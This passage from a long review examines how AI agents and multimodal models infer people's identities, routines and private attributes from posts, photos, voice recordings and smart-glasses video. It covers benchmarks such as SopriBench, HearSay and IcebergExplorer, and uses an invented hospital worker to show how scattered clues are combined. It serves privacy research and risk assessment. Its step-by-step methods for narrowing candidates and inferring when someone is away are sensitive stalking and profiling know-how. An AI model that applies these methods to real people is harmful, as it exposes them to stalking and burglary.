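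Visual clues may help most after a text search has produced a shortlist. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories in half and used one half to search for the other among 10,000 profiles. The right profile was in the top 15 in about 80% of cases, but often wasn't first. A visual clue that fits 1% of strangers would wrongly fit about 100 of the 10,000 profiles, but on average only 0.14 of the 14 wrong profiles on the shortlist. A clue that is far too common for searching all the profiles can therefore be good enough for choosing from the shortlist.

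Pictures can correct mistakes in the same way. If the text points to a man in his sixties but the profile picture shows a young woman, a careful observer drops the match, unless the picture shows someone other than the account holder.

The studies so far don't establish the size of this benefit, because *MultiPriv* leaves out text-only leaks and Lermen and colleagues leave out pictures. Measuring it would require running the single-source and combined conditions described earlier on the same accounts. For Hacker News users like those in the study, searching by text alone already finds 55.2% among 89,000 candidates, so adding pictures could raise recall by at most about 45 points. The actual gain would be smaller, because many of the remaining people won't have posted a useful picture.

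### A masked email and a remark about food

Chen and colleagues describe how an observer can find someone's name even when that person has hidden the obvious details. A researcher posts a screenshot of an email saying that the security conference S&P has accepted their paper for 2025. They mask the personal details but mention that it is their first paper. In another post, the same account mentions great food near campus, and the platform displays the poster's region, a city with only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations.

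The screenshot shows the conference and year, while the food post and displayed region reveal the university. The public list connects the two. Chen and colleagues use the case as an illustration and give no numbers, so the ones here are invented to show the narrowing. Suppose the university has 30,000 students and staff, and the conference accepted 250 papers, each with a different first author, four of whom are from that university.

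| What the observer uses | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Food post and displayed region | 30,000 people at the university |
| Screenshot and public list | 250 first authors |
| All of them | 4 first authors |

With only one such paper, the observer could read the name from the list, but with four they would need another clue, such as the research topic or the poster's age.

Chen and colleagues infer from "first paper" that the poster is the paper's first author, but it could just as well mean that this is the first paper the person has published. A student listed third might write the same. If each of the four papers has five authors from the university, the observer then has up to 20 candidates instead of four. The remark about food could also come from a visitor, although this is less likely if the account mentions the campus regularly.

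The masked screenshot and the harmless remark about food reveal different facts, so neither post leads to the name alone. If the conference had been masked too, the observer would have been left with 30,000 people, and without the food post there would have been 250 first authors, assuming the observer had no other clue to the university. None of this requires a model that can interpret a scene, because the screenshot contributes words, and typing "my first paper got into S&P 2025" would have revealed as much.

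### What it costs to profile someone

*Profiling for Pennies*, a paper from May 2026, measured how much an observer can learn about a person whose name they already have, which is different from what the email case measured. The researchers built an agent called IcebergExplorer, which searches public pages about a person, examines text and images, and keeps a list of facts that it updates. In the main test, 30 first authors from a computer science conference agreed to take part. The agent started with each person's full name and main affiliation, so it didn't have to identify anyone from an anonymous post.

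People checked every fact by hand. The photo rate in the table counts authentic photos that belong to the right person.

| Who or what searched | Facts per person | Correct facts | Photo rate | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0% | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% | 0% | 4.6 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 77.3% | 5.3 minutes |
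| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 76.7% | 13.5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 83.3% | 20.9 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 40% | 18.2 minutes |

Ordinary GPT-4o with search was as accurate as the specialised agent, but it found far fewer facts and no valid photos. The agent refused in 30% of cases when it ran on GPT-4o, and in only one of the 30 cases with GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

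A profile with 96 facts may be less alarming than it sounds, because the most common facts concerned achievements and online presence, which researchers usually want people to find. At 93.1% accuracy, a Gemini profile also contains about seven wrong facts, and a GPT-4.1 profile contains about 21. The experts found far fewer facts but made no mistakes, so someone who has to rely on the result might still prefer the experts' profile.

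The photos are the most relevant result for identifying people in unnamed pictures. The agent started with a name and found a face, but anyone who finds a named photo can also use it to recognise the same person in a picture without a name. Such reference photos seem easy to find for researchers who have staff pages and conference photos.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found 67.8 facts per person in about six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92.3% of the facts, but the accuracy of the source pages was 70.4% and the photo rate fell to 60%. The researchers regard the results as a possible upper bound because academics, who leave more public traces than most people, still made up half of the participants across both tests.

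The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than three dollars, but these figures come from different models. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes per person. GPT-4.1 met the accuracy and time limits in the second test. Even a 21-minute search takes little effort, since the observer doesn't have to do anything while it runs.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people about how invasive different results would feel. Participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than facts stated outright on one page. They disagreed on whether looking through someone's public information invades their privacy at all.

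### Smart glasses

An observer wearing camera glasses can identify someone without starting from a posted picture. In 2024, the Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio demonstrated this with I-XRAY. Their system took faces from the video of Meta's smart glasses and used a face search engine to find web pages showing the same person. A language model then extracted a name from the text on those pages, and public records supplied details such as a home address.

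The project combined existing services, and the students didn't release their code. It showed that, for some people, the whole process of getting from a face to an address could be almost automatic. A demonstration like this doesn't measure how often the system finds nobody or names the wrong person.

Two years later, WIRED reported that Meta itself had been working on face recognition for the glasses. *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published on 4 June 2026, described code for an unreleased feature in the glasses' companion app, Meta AI. The feature, which Meta called NameTag internally, was designed to identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer. Meta had added the code over several updates that year.

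According to Pixel Envy's *Not-Yet-Enabled Code Added to Meta A.I. App*, a commentary on the investigation, three models were already on customers' phones. One detects faces, one crops them and one converts them into biometric data. Outside experts reproduced WIRED's analysis. Meta had never switched on the face-recognition feature for the public, so there is no evidence that anyone used the glasses to identify a stranger.

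Meta removed the code one day after the article appeared. WIRED reported in a follow-up that more than 50 million phones had the app by then. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta denied any connection between the article and the removal.

Meta described the work as exploratory. In PhoneArena's *Why you should be worried about Meta's hidden feature*, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels says that nothing had shipped to consumers and that the company had made no final decision. Meta had not shipped a working feature, but it had sent the code to millions of phones. The company also denied secretly building a central database of users' faces.

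In April, well before the discovery, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap NameTag, saying stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers in public without being noticed. The groups included the American Civil Liberties Union and EPIC, an American privacy organisation whose short notice, *WIRED* (2026), quotes WIRED magazine's account of the appeal.

How far that fear applies depends on whose faces the system can compare. Accounts of an internal memo, which The New York Times reported on in February 2026, described two possible versions. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), one would have recognised only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, while the other would have recognised others too. The narrower version wouldn't give a stranger the hospital worker's name, but it could still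 identify her to a colleague from her ward who might not have recognised her across the street, and so reveal where she spends her evening.

Storing faces can expose people's movements even when the system has no names for them. Constantin reports that NameTag's design stored unrecognised faces on the phone. Software can in principle use a stored faceprint to establish that the same unknown woman was at the tram stop on Monday and outside the choir's rehearsal room on Thursday. If the wearer later learns her name, they can connect it to both sightings.

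People near someone wearing Meta's smart glasses may not notice they are on camera. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that some people physically disable it to film in secret.

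## Checking for activity: routines spread over many posts

An observer who has the hospital worker's name and address still doesn't know when she is out, which may be what a burglar or a former partner most wants to know. Her posts can reveal that too, but a single post seldom does. A photo taken on a tram shows only that she took a tram once, and even a first-person video, which can show an activity as it happens, covers only one occasion.

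### What a routine consists of

To infer a routine, an observer needs evidence of repetition, order and time. Pictures show places, clothes and objects but may not reveal the time, since a dark street looks much the same at six in the morning and ten at night. Captions often show the order, as in "choir tomorrow" or "coffee before work", and words like "again" suggest repetition. Posting times give the weekday and hour if the person posts during the activity.

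Suppose the hospital worker's account includes these four posts:

| Posted | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 07:20 | An empty tram at dawn | "That was the last one, now sleep" |
| Thursday, 18:40 | Sheet music on her lap | "Late again" |
| Thursday, one week later, 21:15 | Beer glasses next to a music folder | "Worth the sore throat" |
| Thursday, two weeks later, 18:45 | None | "Number 9 is stuck, start without me" |

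The first picture could show her going to work or coming home, but the caption suggests that she is coming home from a night shift. The last caption refers to something unnamed that would start without her, and the sheet music from two weeks earlier suggests that it is a rehearsal. Together, the posts imply that she is out on Thursdays from about a quarter to seven until after nine.

Sometimes a single word reveals a routine that an observer would otherwise have to infer from many posts. *What Your Posts Reveal* includes a sample post by an invented legal specialist in Hong Kong, who complains that the 9 a.m. train on her line is always packed. A clock in the photo shows 08:45. That one post reveals most of her commute, because "always" implies that she takes the train regularly.

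### Combining posts and combining modalities

An observer who reads all four of the hospital worker's posts combines pictures with text and also combines information from different days. The captions and posting times alone suggest that she has a regular appointment on Thursday evenings. Deleting the pictures would therefore hide that she goes to choir, but an observer could still infer that her flat is empty at that time.

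Studies of routines and habits often add images to text and combine many posts at the same time, so a better result could come from either change or both. To separate the effects, a tester would run the model on the text of each post, each complete post, the text of all posts together, and all complete posts together. Lermen and colleagues' work on matching accounts used only the text of many posts, and KoreaGEO used one photo and its caption at a time.

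### A benchmark with planned leaks

*What Your Posts Reveal* introduced the benchmark SopriBench in June 2026. It contains 50 synthetic users with ten posts each, and 1,569 images in total. To make the users plausible, the researchers studied posting patterns in 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform for lifestyle posts, without copying their content. Each synthetic user has up to 28 attributes, including daily routine, hobbies, occupation and home address. A language model planned which attributes to leak and divided the clues among captions, pictures and other details.

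The posts leak 781 of the 1,393 attributes, or about 16 per user. Of the leaked attributes, 8.0% appear openly in a post, 28.6% require interpreting a single post, and 63.4% can be inferred only by combining several posts. The benchmark also has a separate difficulty label, which puts the share that needs more than one post at 50.7% instead. The researchers built this mixture of leaks themselves, so neither figure estimates how real accounts leak.

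### Calculating the Privacy Exposure Score

Most tests count an answer as right or wrong, which treats a correct country like a correct street. The Privacy Exposure Score (PES) also considers how precise an answer is and how sensitive the fact is:

PES = Σ(*g* × *s*) / Σ*s*

For each leaked attribute, *g* is the precision of the observer's answer, from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for a fully precise one. A home address, for example, has five levels: country, province, city, district and address. An answer with the right city but the wrong district earns credit only for the city. The sensitivity, *s*, runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the attribute's value, so the occupation "teacher" scores low and "undercover police officer" scores 5.

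The following example uses two observers and three invented attributes of the hospital worker. It assumes that each level of precision adds the same amount to *g*.

| Attribute | *s* | Careful observer | *g* | *g* × *s* | Hasty observer | *g* | *g* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | 1 | Choir | 1 | 1 | Choir | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation | 2 | No answer | 0 | 0 | Works in health care | 0.33 | 0.67 |
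| Home address | 4 | Right district | 0.8 | 3.2 | Right province, wrong city | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 7 | | | 4.2 | | | 3.27 |

The careful observer's PES is 4.2 / 7 = 0.60, and the hasty observer's is 3.27 / 7 = 0.47. Plain accuracy, which counts every attribute with a *g* above zero, reverses the ranking because the careful observer gets two out of three attributes and the hasty one gets all three.

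The PES measures how much of the available information an observer extracts, not how exposed a person is. Someone who leaks only a hobby gets the maximum score of 1 if the observer guesses it, while someone whose district has leaked may get 0.60. The score also covers only the 781 leaked attributes, so it doesn't penalize a system for inventing facts about the other 612.

### How Argus connects the posts

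Argus, the same team's research system, forms guesses from its notes on all the posts together. It then decides which guess to check next and what evidence would settle it. A guess with good enough evidence becomes a finding that can support later guesses, while one with too little stays open. Argus has a fixed limit on how much checking it does for each user.

The same method can locate a user's home. In one example, a photo shows the sign of a housing complex, but several cities have a complex with that name, so Argus leaves the location open. A later photo includes a small notice about a property management fee and the name of a district. The district identifies the city, and published pictures of the complex match the first photo. The fee notice suggests that the user lives there rather than just visiting. A simpler agent with the same tools detected both clues but never returned to the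 sign.

That simpler agent was the strongest of the five methods that the researchers compared with Argus. Its PES was 0.44, and Argus's was 25% higher, at 0.55. The test covered only 50 users, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 0.15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Extra computation may explain part of the improvement, since Argus called its models about 46 times per user and the simpler agent seven or eight times. But the record that links posts, evidence and guesses clearly matters, because without it Argus's score for facts that need several posts fell from 0.56 to 0.38, about the same as the simpler agent's 0.39.

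Removing the verification step raised Argus's plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74 but lowered its PES from 0.55 to 0.50. Without verification, Argus found a few more facts but described them less exactly, because it accepted plausible guesses that it would otherwise have left open or narrowed down. The average precision of all answers, with misses counted as zero, fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Dividing by the accuracy gives the average precision of the answers that were at least partly right, which fell from about 0.85 to 0.77.

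A language model graded all these answers. In a sample of 546 decisions, people agreed with its grades 94.0% of the time on whether an answer addressed the right attribute and 91.2% of the time on how precise the answer was.

### Results by type of clue

*What Your Posts Reveal* also breaks the scores down by where the clues to a fact are:

| Where the clues are | All text, no images | VLM, one post at a time | Simpler agent | Argus |
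|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one post | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Image in one post | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Text and image of one post | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Several posts | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The VLM scored twice as high as the text-only method on facts that need both the text and the image of a post. But no method received the images alone, so neither a fusion gain nor a single-modality oracle can be calculated. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding images, because the text-only method read all of a user's posts together while the VLM read them separately.

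The text-only method scored 0.17 on facts whose clues are supposed to be in an image, so it must have guessed or found hints in the text. The first row is also weak evidence, since only 1.4% of the leaked attributes, about 11, fall into it. Argus's overall score of 0.55 is lower than its score in all four rows, which can't happen if the overall score is a weighted average of them. The exact values therefore deserve some caution.

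The last row is more informative because the simpler agent and Argus had the same posts and images. Argus still scored 0.17 higher on facts that need several posts, so the gain comes from how it handles the posts, not from an added modality.

### Many photos without captions

Pictures from different occasions can also reveal habits without any text. Liu and colleagues built a dataset called PAPI from 2,510 photos of their 251 volunteers' collections, and their multi-step system, HolmesEye, inferred the volunteers' attributes from the photos alone. For daily routine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77.9% with a single request and 87.9% as part of HolmesEye. The researchers treated routine as a graded rating, so the score doesn't mean the system can infer when someone leaves home.

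To find out how much it helps to compare photos, they removed the step in which HolmesEye examines them in groups:

| Attribute | Without group comparison | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Daily routine | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| Spending power | 80.9% | 88.9% |
| Occupation | 79.6% | 94.3% |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 84.9% | 90.5% |

Comparing photos helped a lot with identifying occupation, perhaps because one picture of a laboratory could be from a visit, but three pictures in different lab coats are probably from a job. It helped little with routine, which is less surprising given that the pictures had no dates. Comparison wasn't uniquely important, since removing any of the other steps also lowered the average score by four to six points. However, the system without the comparison step could still look at all the photos together when it asked follow-up questions, so the test may understate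 how much comparison helps.

The volunteers also picked which photos to submit, so the photos weren't a random sample of their lives. Some volunteers protected their privacy by submitting similar public images instead of their own.

### From separate answers to a timeline

In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) used software to write an account of a person's activities. They used about 11,000 pictures of celebrities, 1,500 of cars and 1,451 of tattoos. Six freely available VLMs answered ten questions about each picture, such as who was in it or where a car was parked. A language model then combined answers that seemed to concern the same person or object into a narrative, which the researchers call a privacy chain.

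The published chains are less coherent than the idea suggests. In one, the singer Rihanna is either holding a beer next to a friend or attending an event in a red dress. The scenes have no date or order, so they don't form a timeline. Another places a silver Bentley on a lawn and by the ocean, but the number plate isn't visible, so these could be two different cars. A third describes a koi tattoo on either a person's back or their arm, which could easily mean two people.

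The researchers measured only the individual answers, because chains are harder to evaluate. Depending on the model, 2% to 50% of the answers about celebrities contained the right name. These rates wouldn't apply to the hospital worker, whose face the models are unlikely to know. The study shows how easily software can combine scattered answers into a confident story, but not how often that story is true.

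Models that read details more accurately could make such chains more reliable. For example, a matching number plate is strong evidence that two pictures show the same car, unlike a matching colour and make. When the six models reported a number plate, they got the full number right in only 1.4% of cases, but another model, MiniCPM-V, read 87.1% of the plates correctly.

### What text and images add for real users

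*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of combining modalities from that of combining posts. The benchmark uses the timelines of 171 real people, with an average of 177 posts and 130 images each. The task is to infer interests in seven areas, such as sport, food, travel and pets, and to distinguish lasting interests from recent ones. Interests don't show when a person does something, but like routines, they become visible through repetition.

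For 100 of these people, the researchers gave two models four versions of the same posts: the text alone, descriptions of the images alone, both together, and both with posting times. The differences between versions therefore come from the kind of material included. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of real interests that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

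| Material | Areas of interest, Qwen3.5-35B | Areas of interest, GPT-4o-mini | Specific interests, Qwen3.5-35B | Specific interests, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Image descriptions | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Both, with posting times | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Both models did better with text and images together, and the gain was large for GPT-4o-mini. The image descriptions were about as useful as the text, and slightly more useful when Qwen inferred specific interests, although Zhang and colleagues call text the main source. The models received only descriptions of the images, so they couldn't use background details that the descriptions left out.

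The gain may come from photos and text revealing different facts about a person, such as a dog in the photos and a taste in music in the text, so it doesn't prove that the models interpreted the two jointly. The results by area fit this explanation, because models recognised pets and games, which are easy to see in pictures, more reliably than travel or entertainment. Only comparison with a single-modality oracle could show how much of the gain remains after accounting for these separate contributions.

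Posting times hardly helped the models, although they are essential for identifying a routine. The researchers found no sign that the models worked out how an interest was spread over the months. The best result among the six models tested came from GPT-5.4, which scored 0.39 for lasting interests but only 0.12 for recent ones when it summarised the timelines in blocks of 20 posts. A person who sorts the posts by weekday might therefore find a routine that a model misses.

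### Routines that don't exist

An observer who looks for a routine will usually find one, even if none exists. If someone posts on ten random days, the chance that at least three of those posts fall on the same weekday is 85%. If the observer had already picked Thursday because of a caption, the chance of three or more Thursday posts would be only 16%. Three posts on the same weekday are therefore much better evidence of a routine if the observer chose that day before checking the dates than if they chose it afterward.

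Repeated posts about one event make a coincidence look even more like a habit, but five pictures from one concert are evidence of only one evening. In a first sorting of interests, *SocialPersona* counted near-identical posts as one and classified an interest as lasting only if it had the equivalent of three separate posts from at least two different months. That is a sensible minimum for a routine too, though establishing a weekly appointment takes more evidence.

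Old photos mislead an observer who relies on the posting time. The invented legal specialist from Hong Kong also posts pictures of Wuhan and explains in the caption that she found them on her hard disk. Without the caption, an observer might conclude that she was away that week. Models also tend to rely on outdated information. *StreamProfileBench* (2026) tested 14 language models on more than 120,000 posts from over 7,000 real users and found that they favoured established traits and performed poorly when interests faded. If the hospital worker left the choir in spring, a model might still predict that she would be out on Thursdays in autumn.

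People also post pictures of things that aren't theirs. The instructions for building *SocialPersona*'s reference profiles warn against inferring a hobby or ownership from one image, because the image could be a joke or a repost, or could show somebody else's pet, car or food. Even after automated checks, human reviewers removed 8% of the proposed interests for lack of evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made this kind of mistake with one of the real users, who had posted about restaurant meals and a shop-bought birthday cake. The model listed baking as an interest, although nothing in the timeline showed the user baking. The hospital worker's cake on the windowsill could easily lead to the same conclusion, even if she bought it.

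Staged pictures distort a profile more systematically. People photograph restaurant meals more often than leftovers, which may be one reason the models in Liu and colleagues' study tended to place people in higher socioeconomic groups than their own. An observer could also mistake something a person does once a year for a weekly habit.

Models also miss real habits. Another *SocialPersona* user mentioned walks through the city in short, casual posts, one with the caption "Late night walk" and four photos. All four models in that comparison missed the interest because no single post made it obvious. Such scattered evidence gives users some protection against a model that reads a timeline once, but less against a system like Argus, which keeps weak clues and returns to them.

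## Checking recordings: voice, background sound and video

So far, the hospital worker's voice message has revealed only an accent and some singing in the background, but recordings usually reveal more. People recording a message focus on what they are saying, so they often miss what else the microphone picks up.

### The layers of a recording

Suppose she films the joke on the tram to rehearsal, pointing the phone at her music folder so that her face stays out of view. A silent frame from the clip would show a folder, a knee and part of a seat. The rest of the clip adds four layers:

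| Layer | What it adds to the silent frame | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The person in the joke works nights on a ward | Whether she is that person |
| Voice | The speaker is probably a woman with a regional accent | Where she lives now |
| Background sound | An announcement names the next stop | Whether she gets off there |
| Moving picture | She closes the folder and stands up | Which stop it is |

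A tester can extend the earlier comparison of photo and caption to find out which part of a recording causes a leak. The model would separately receive a still frame, the silent video, a transcript, the sound alone and the complete clip. A transcript removes both the voice and the background sound, but separating those two is harder.

Smart speakers and similar devices that detect alarms, breaking glass or coughs may send the cloud a list of numbers computed by an audio encoder instead of the recording itself. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) tested whether these numbers can still be used to identify a speaker. Chhaglani ran 100 two-second speech clips from five people through four such encoders, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the speakers from the numbers. With one sample clip per person, its accuracy averaged between 43% and 72% depending on the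 encoder, compared with 20% for guessing. Five speakers are too few to predict how well this would work among many people, but the test shows that a representation designed for background sounds can still contain information that helps tell speakers apart.

Recordings also expose people who never agreed to be in them. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, treat leaks about bystanders and surroundings as a separate kind of privacy risk. They cite evidence that models may fail to distinguish the user's voice from background voices, and so transcribe and analyse other people's private conversations. If the hospital worker recorded a message on the ward, the recording might capture a colleague mentioning a patient's name.

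### What a voice reveals without the words

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on 22,064 recordings. For each clip, the model had to infer one of eight attributes of the speaker. Many clips came from public lectures, with labels taken from official biographies and public records. Existing datasets supplied the weight and health labels, and the health clips contain coughs, laughs and sighs instead of speech.

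The table gives the average accuracy of the nine models that the researchers class as open, and the best result from any of the 13. The last two columns show how often the models refused to answer.

| Attribute | Open models, average | Best of all models | Refusals, open models | Refusals, GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.89% | 96.44% | 0.62% | 63.44% |
| Health | 42.94% | 49.60% | 10.22% | 20.16% |
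| Age | 30.51% | 50.32% | 0.80% | 25.87% |
| Social stratum | 26.63% | 47.16% | 4.86% | 49.26% |
| Accent | 25.90% | 54.05% | 0.12% | 54.35% |
| Income | 25.87% | 61.19% | 20.08% | 94.17% |
| Weight | 25.02% | 43.77% | 11.45% | 100% |
| Education | 14.52% | 58.25% | 5.30% | 65.00% |

Gender is the only attribute that most of the models inferred reliably. In the paper's examples, health is labelled as either healthy or ill. If those are the only two options and about equally common, the best health score, 49.60%, is no better than guessing.

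The high scores for education and income both come from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which got only 8.02% right on social stratum. A model that could infer wealth from a voice should do reasonably well on both income and social stratum, so some of Qwen3-Omni-Flash's success may come from a tendency to give answers that happen to fit the dataset.

Wang and colleagues also gave models only the transcripts, to rule out the words as the source of the results. The models scored well below their results with audio, and even below random guessing, so they must have used something in the recordings that the transcripts lack. However, a score below random guessing usually means that models are avoiding the question, so this control probably understates how much can be inferred from the words. Random guessing is a safer baseline, and models given audio beat it on most attributes.

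Recordings also contain clues besides the words and the voice. One model correctly inferred that a speaker had a doctorate, and cited the "formal, academic setting" of the speech as part of its reason. The instructions were to consider only the sound of the voice, but nothing forced the models to follow them.

A further control tested each model on empty recordings to find its default guesses. Weaker models such as MERaLION and Kimi-Audio gave much the same answers whether or not the recording contained a voice, particularly about income. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers changed a lot when there was a voice, which is evidence that it used the sound.

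Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen3-Omni-Flash, whose accuracy for accent rose by 22.1%, but made some other models less accurate. These figures may be unreliable because they don't fit the main results. For example, the paper reports that Kimi-Audio's accuracy for income fell by 13.7%, although it had scored only 1.98% in the main test.

### Models that refuse or avoid the question

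Like *MultiPriv*, HearSay counts refusals as wrong answers, which explains some of the lowest scores. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight, so it scored 0%. For gender, it refused 63.44% of the questions and got 4.26% of the total right. That is about 12% of the questions it didn't refuse, far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because it gave evasive answers that the AI judge didn't class as refusals.

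Gemini 2.5 Pro is more worrying. Of all the income questions, it refused 46.33% and answered 34.58% correctly, so it was right on about 64% of those it answered. That is slightly better than Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which refused almost none, though the questions Gemini answered may have been easier.

Models also refuse inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61.12% of questions about income but only 1.55% of those about gender, which it inferred with 94.12% accuracy. Among the open models, MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused 95.51% of the income questions, while MERaLION and Qwen2-Audio refused none.

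### Pairing an audio model with a language model

An audio model can detect hesitation or a dog in the background but may be poor at inferring what such details imply. A language model reasons better but receives only a transcript and perhaps a written list of sounds. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a system called Gifts.

The language model guides the audio model, which makes a first inference from the recording. The language model then prompts it with follow-up questions that need only a few words in reply, because audio models tend to include made-up details in long answers. If the replies don't support the inference, the language model revises it. Suppose the audio model infers that the hospital worker is a singer because it detects people warming up. The language model could prompt it to check whether the speaker herself is singing, and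 drop the inference if the answer is no.

The researchers tested Gifts on attributes such as age, accent, health, occupation and marital status. It beat audio models alone by 9.8% to 40.7%, language models alone by 15.5% to 23.5%, and other ways of pairing the two by 4.4% to 27.8%. These comparisons are between ways of processing the same recording, so they don't show what sound adds to an image. But they suggest that a test with a single audio model can underestimate what a determined observer could infer.

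The test recordings probably contain more clues than an ordinary voice message. Some come from television dramas that premiered after September 2024, so the models were unlikely to remember them. But actors and scriptwriters want the audience to recognise a character's class, health or personality. HearSay criticises this kind of benchmark for containing too much information and lacking verified labels. The rest are real recordings, which Gifts selected because they pointed to particular attributes.

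### When inferred traits single someone out

Inferring that a speaker is a middle-aged woman with a foreign accent might identify her, but only in a small group. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, measured how identifying such attributes were among 72 celebrities with recordings on YouTube. They used four attributes: gender, age (three groups), accent (29 categories, using nationality as a proxy) and profession (six types).

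The researchers trained a classifier for each attribute and averaged its predictions over many clips of each person, about 340 on average. They then counted how many of the 72 shared each combination of traits:

| Speakers | With true attributes | With inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| In a group of fewer than five | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| In a group of fewer than ten | 72.2% | 80.6% |

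The classifiers correctly identified gender for 99% of the speakers, age for 83%, accent for 75% and profession for 60%. If those errors are independent, only about 37% of the profiles were correct on all four attributes. The errors gave some protection by reducing the number of unique speakers from 28 to 23, but they also broke up some of the larger groups, leaving more people with only a few others like them.

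A person's inferred profile can be unique but wrong. To test whether such profiles could still identify someone, Rahman and colleagues inferred a new profile from a single clip of each person. They then looked for speakers with the same inferred profile among the 72, choosing at random if several matched. This identified the right person in 33% of cases, compared with 1.4% by chance. When they compared the clip's profile with everyone's true attributes instead, the success rate was 28%.

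Wrong labels can therefore help an observer if they are consistent. If a classifier wrongly labels every recording of the hospital worker "actor", the observer can still use that label to link her recordings.

The 31.9% doesn't apply to a whole town. Four attributes with 2, 3, 29 and 6 possible values allow 1,044 combinations, or at most about 10 bits of information. In a town of a million, each combination would fit about 960 people on average. Rahman and colleagues argue that 72 speakers are enough because earlier research found that a few traits can isolate people even in large datasets. That research supports the general concern, but the share of unique people depends on the size and variety of the group. The result is more relevant to someone already known to belong to a choir, a class or a small workplace, although most such groups include fewer nationalities than these celebrities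 do.

### Matching a face to a voice

An observer may have a voice message from one account and a face from another. Face-voice matching estimates whether the voice and face belong to the same person, even without video of that person speaking.

Researchers train two encoders, one for faces and one for voices, to produce vectors in a shared space. Training on many videos of people talking moves the face and voice vectors of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The distance between the vectors for an unfamiliar face and voice then indicates how likely they are to belong to the same person.

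Kim and Kang (2026), in *Face and Voice Cross-modal Association with Learning Convex Feature Embedding*, improved on this by adding a third vector between a person's face and voice vectors. In each training step, the system mixes the two in random proportions, and the mixture helps draw both towards the same region. They used 21,063 clips of 1,251 celebrities, with different people for training and testing.

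The researchers also re-ran older methods, including one from 2018, with the same modern networks for processing faces and voices. The first row of the table measures how often a true pair scores higher than a false one. In the other two rows, the system chooses between two candidates. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Task | 2018 method, any two people | 2018 method, same sex | 2026 method, any two people | 2026 method, same sex |
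|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell true pairs from false ones | 81.88% | 63.09% | 89.71% | 80.85% |
| Find the face for a voice | 80.82% | 65.92% | 88.79% | 78.69% |
| Find the voice for a face | 80.98% | 65.94% | 88.63% | 78.32% |

Much of the 2018 method's success came from recognising sex in both the face and the voice. When sex no longer helped, its lead over guessing on the first task fell from about 32 points to 13. The newer method kept about 31 points of its 40-point lead, so it picks up considerably more information besides sex.

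Age and nationality provide further clues. When Arsha Nagrani and colleagues introduced the 2018 method, they reported 78.5% accuracy on the first task for unfamiliar people. Accuracy fell to 61.1% when the two candidates were the same sex, and to 58.8% when they also shared a nationality and age group, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Even the 2026 method can't identify someone in a large population. At the setting where both kinds of error are equally common, it rejects 19.19% of true pairs and accepts the same share of false ones. In a city of a million, it would accept about 192,000 strangers. A match at that setting gives about two bits of information, and sex may account for up to half of that. When the system ranked larger collections of faces or voices, its average precision was only about 9%, compared with 100% for a perfect ranking.

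Like other weak clues, a voice-face match is more useful for narrowing a list than for picking one person from it. Suppose the observer compares the hospital worker's voice with the faces of the 14 women in the choir photo. If her face has an 80.85% chance of scoring higher than any one of the others, two or three of the 13 other women would still score higher than her on average. The observer might drop the lowest-scoring half of the list, at some risk of dropping the worker too, but would need other evidence to choose among the rest.

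If one of her public videos shows her speaking, it already connects her face to her voice, so the observer can compare that voice directly with the anonymous message instead of using this method. Comparing two recordings of a voice is generally much more reliable than guessing from a face how someone sounds.

### Linking people to their devices

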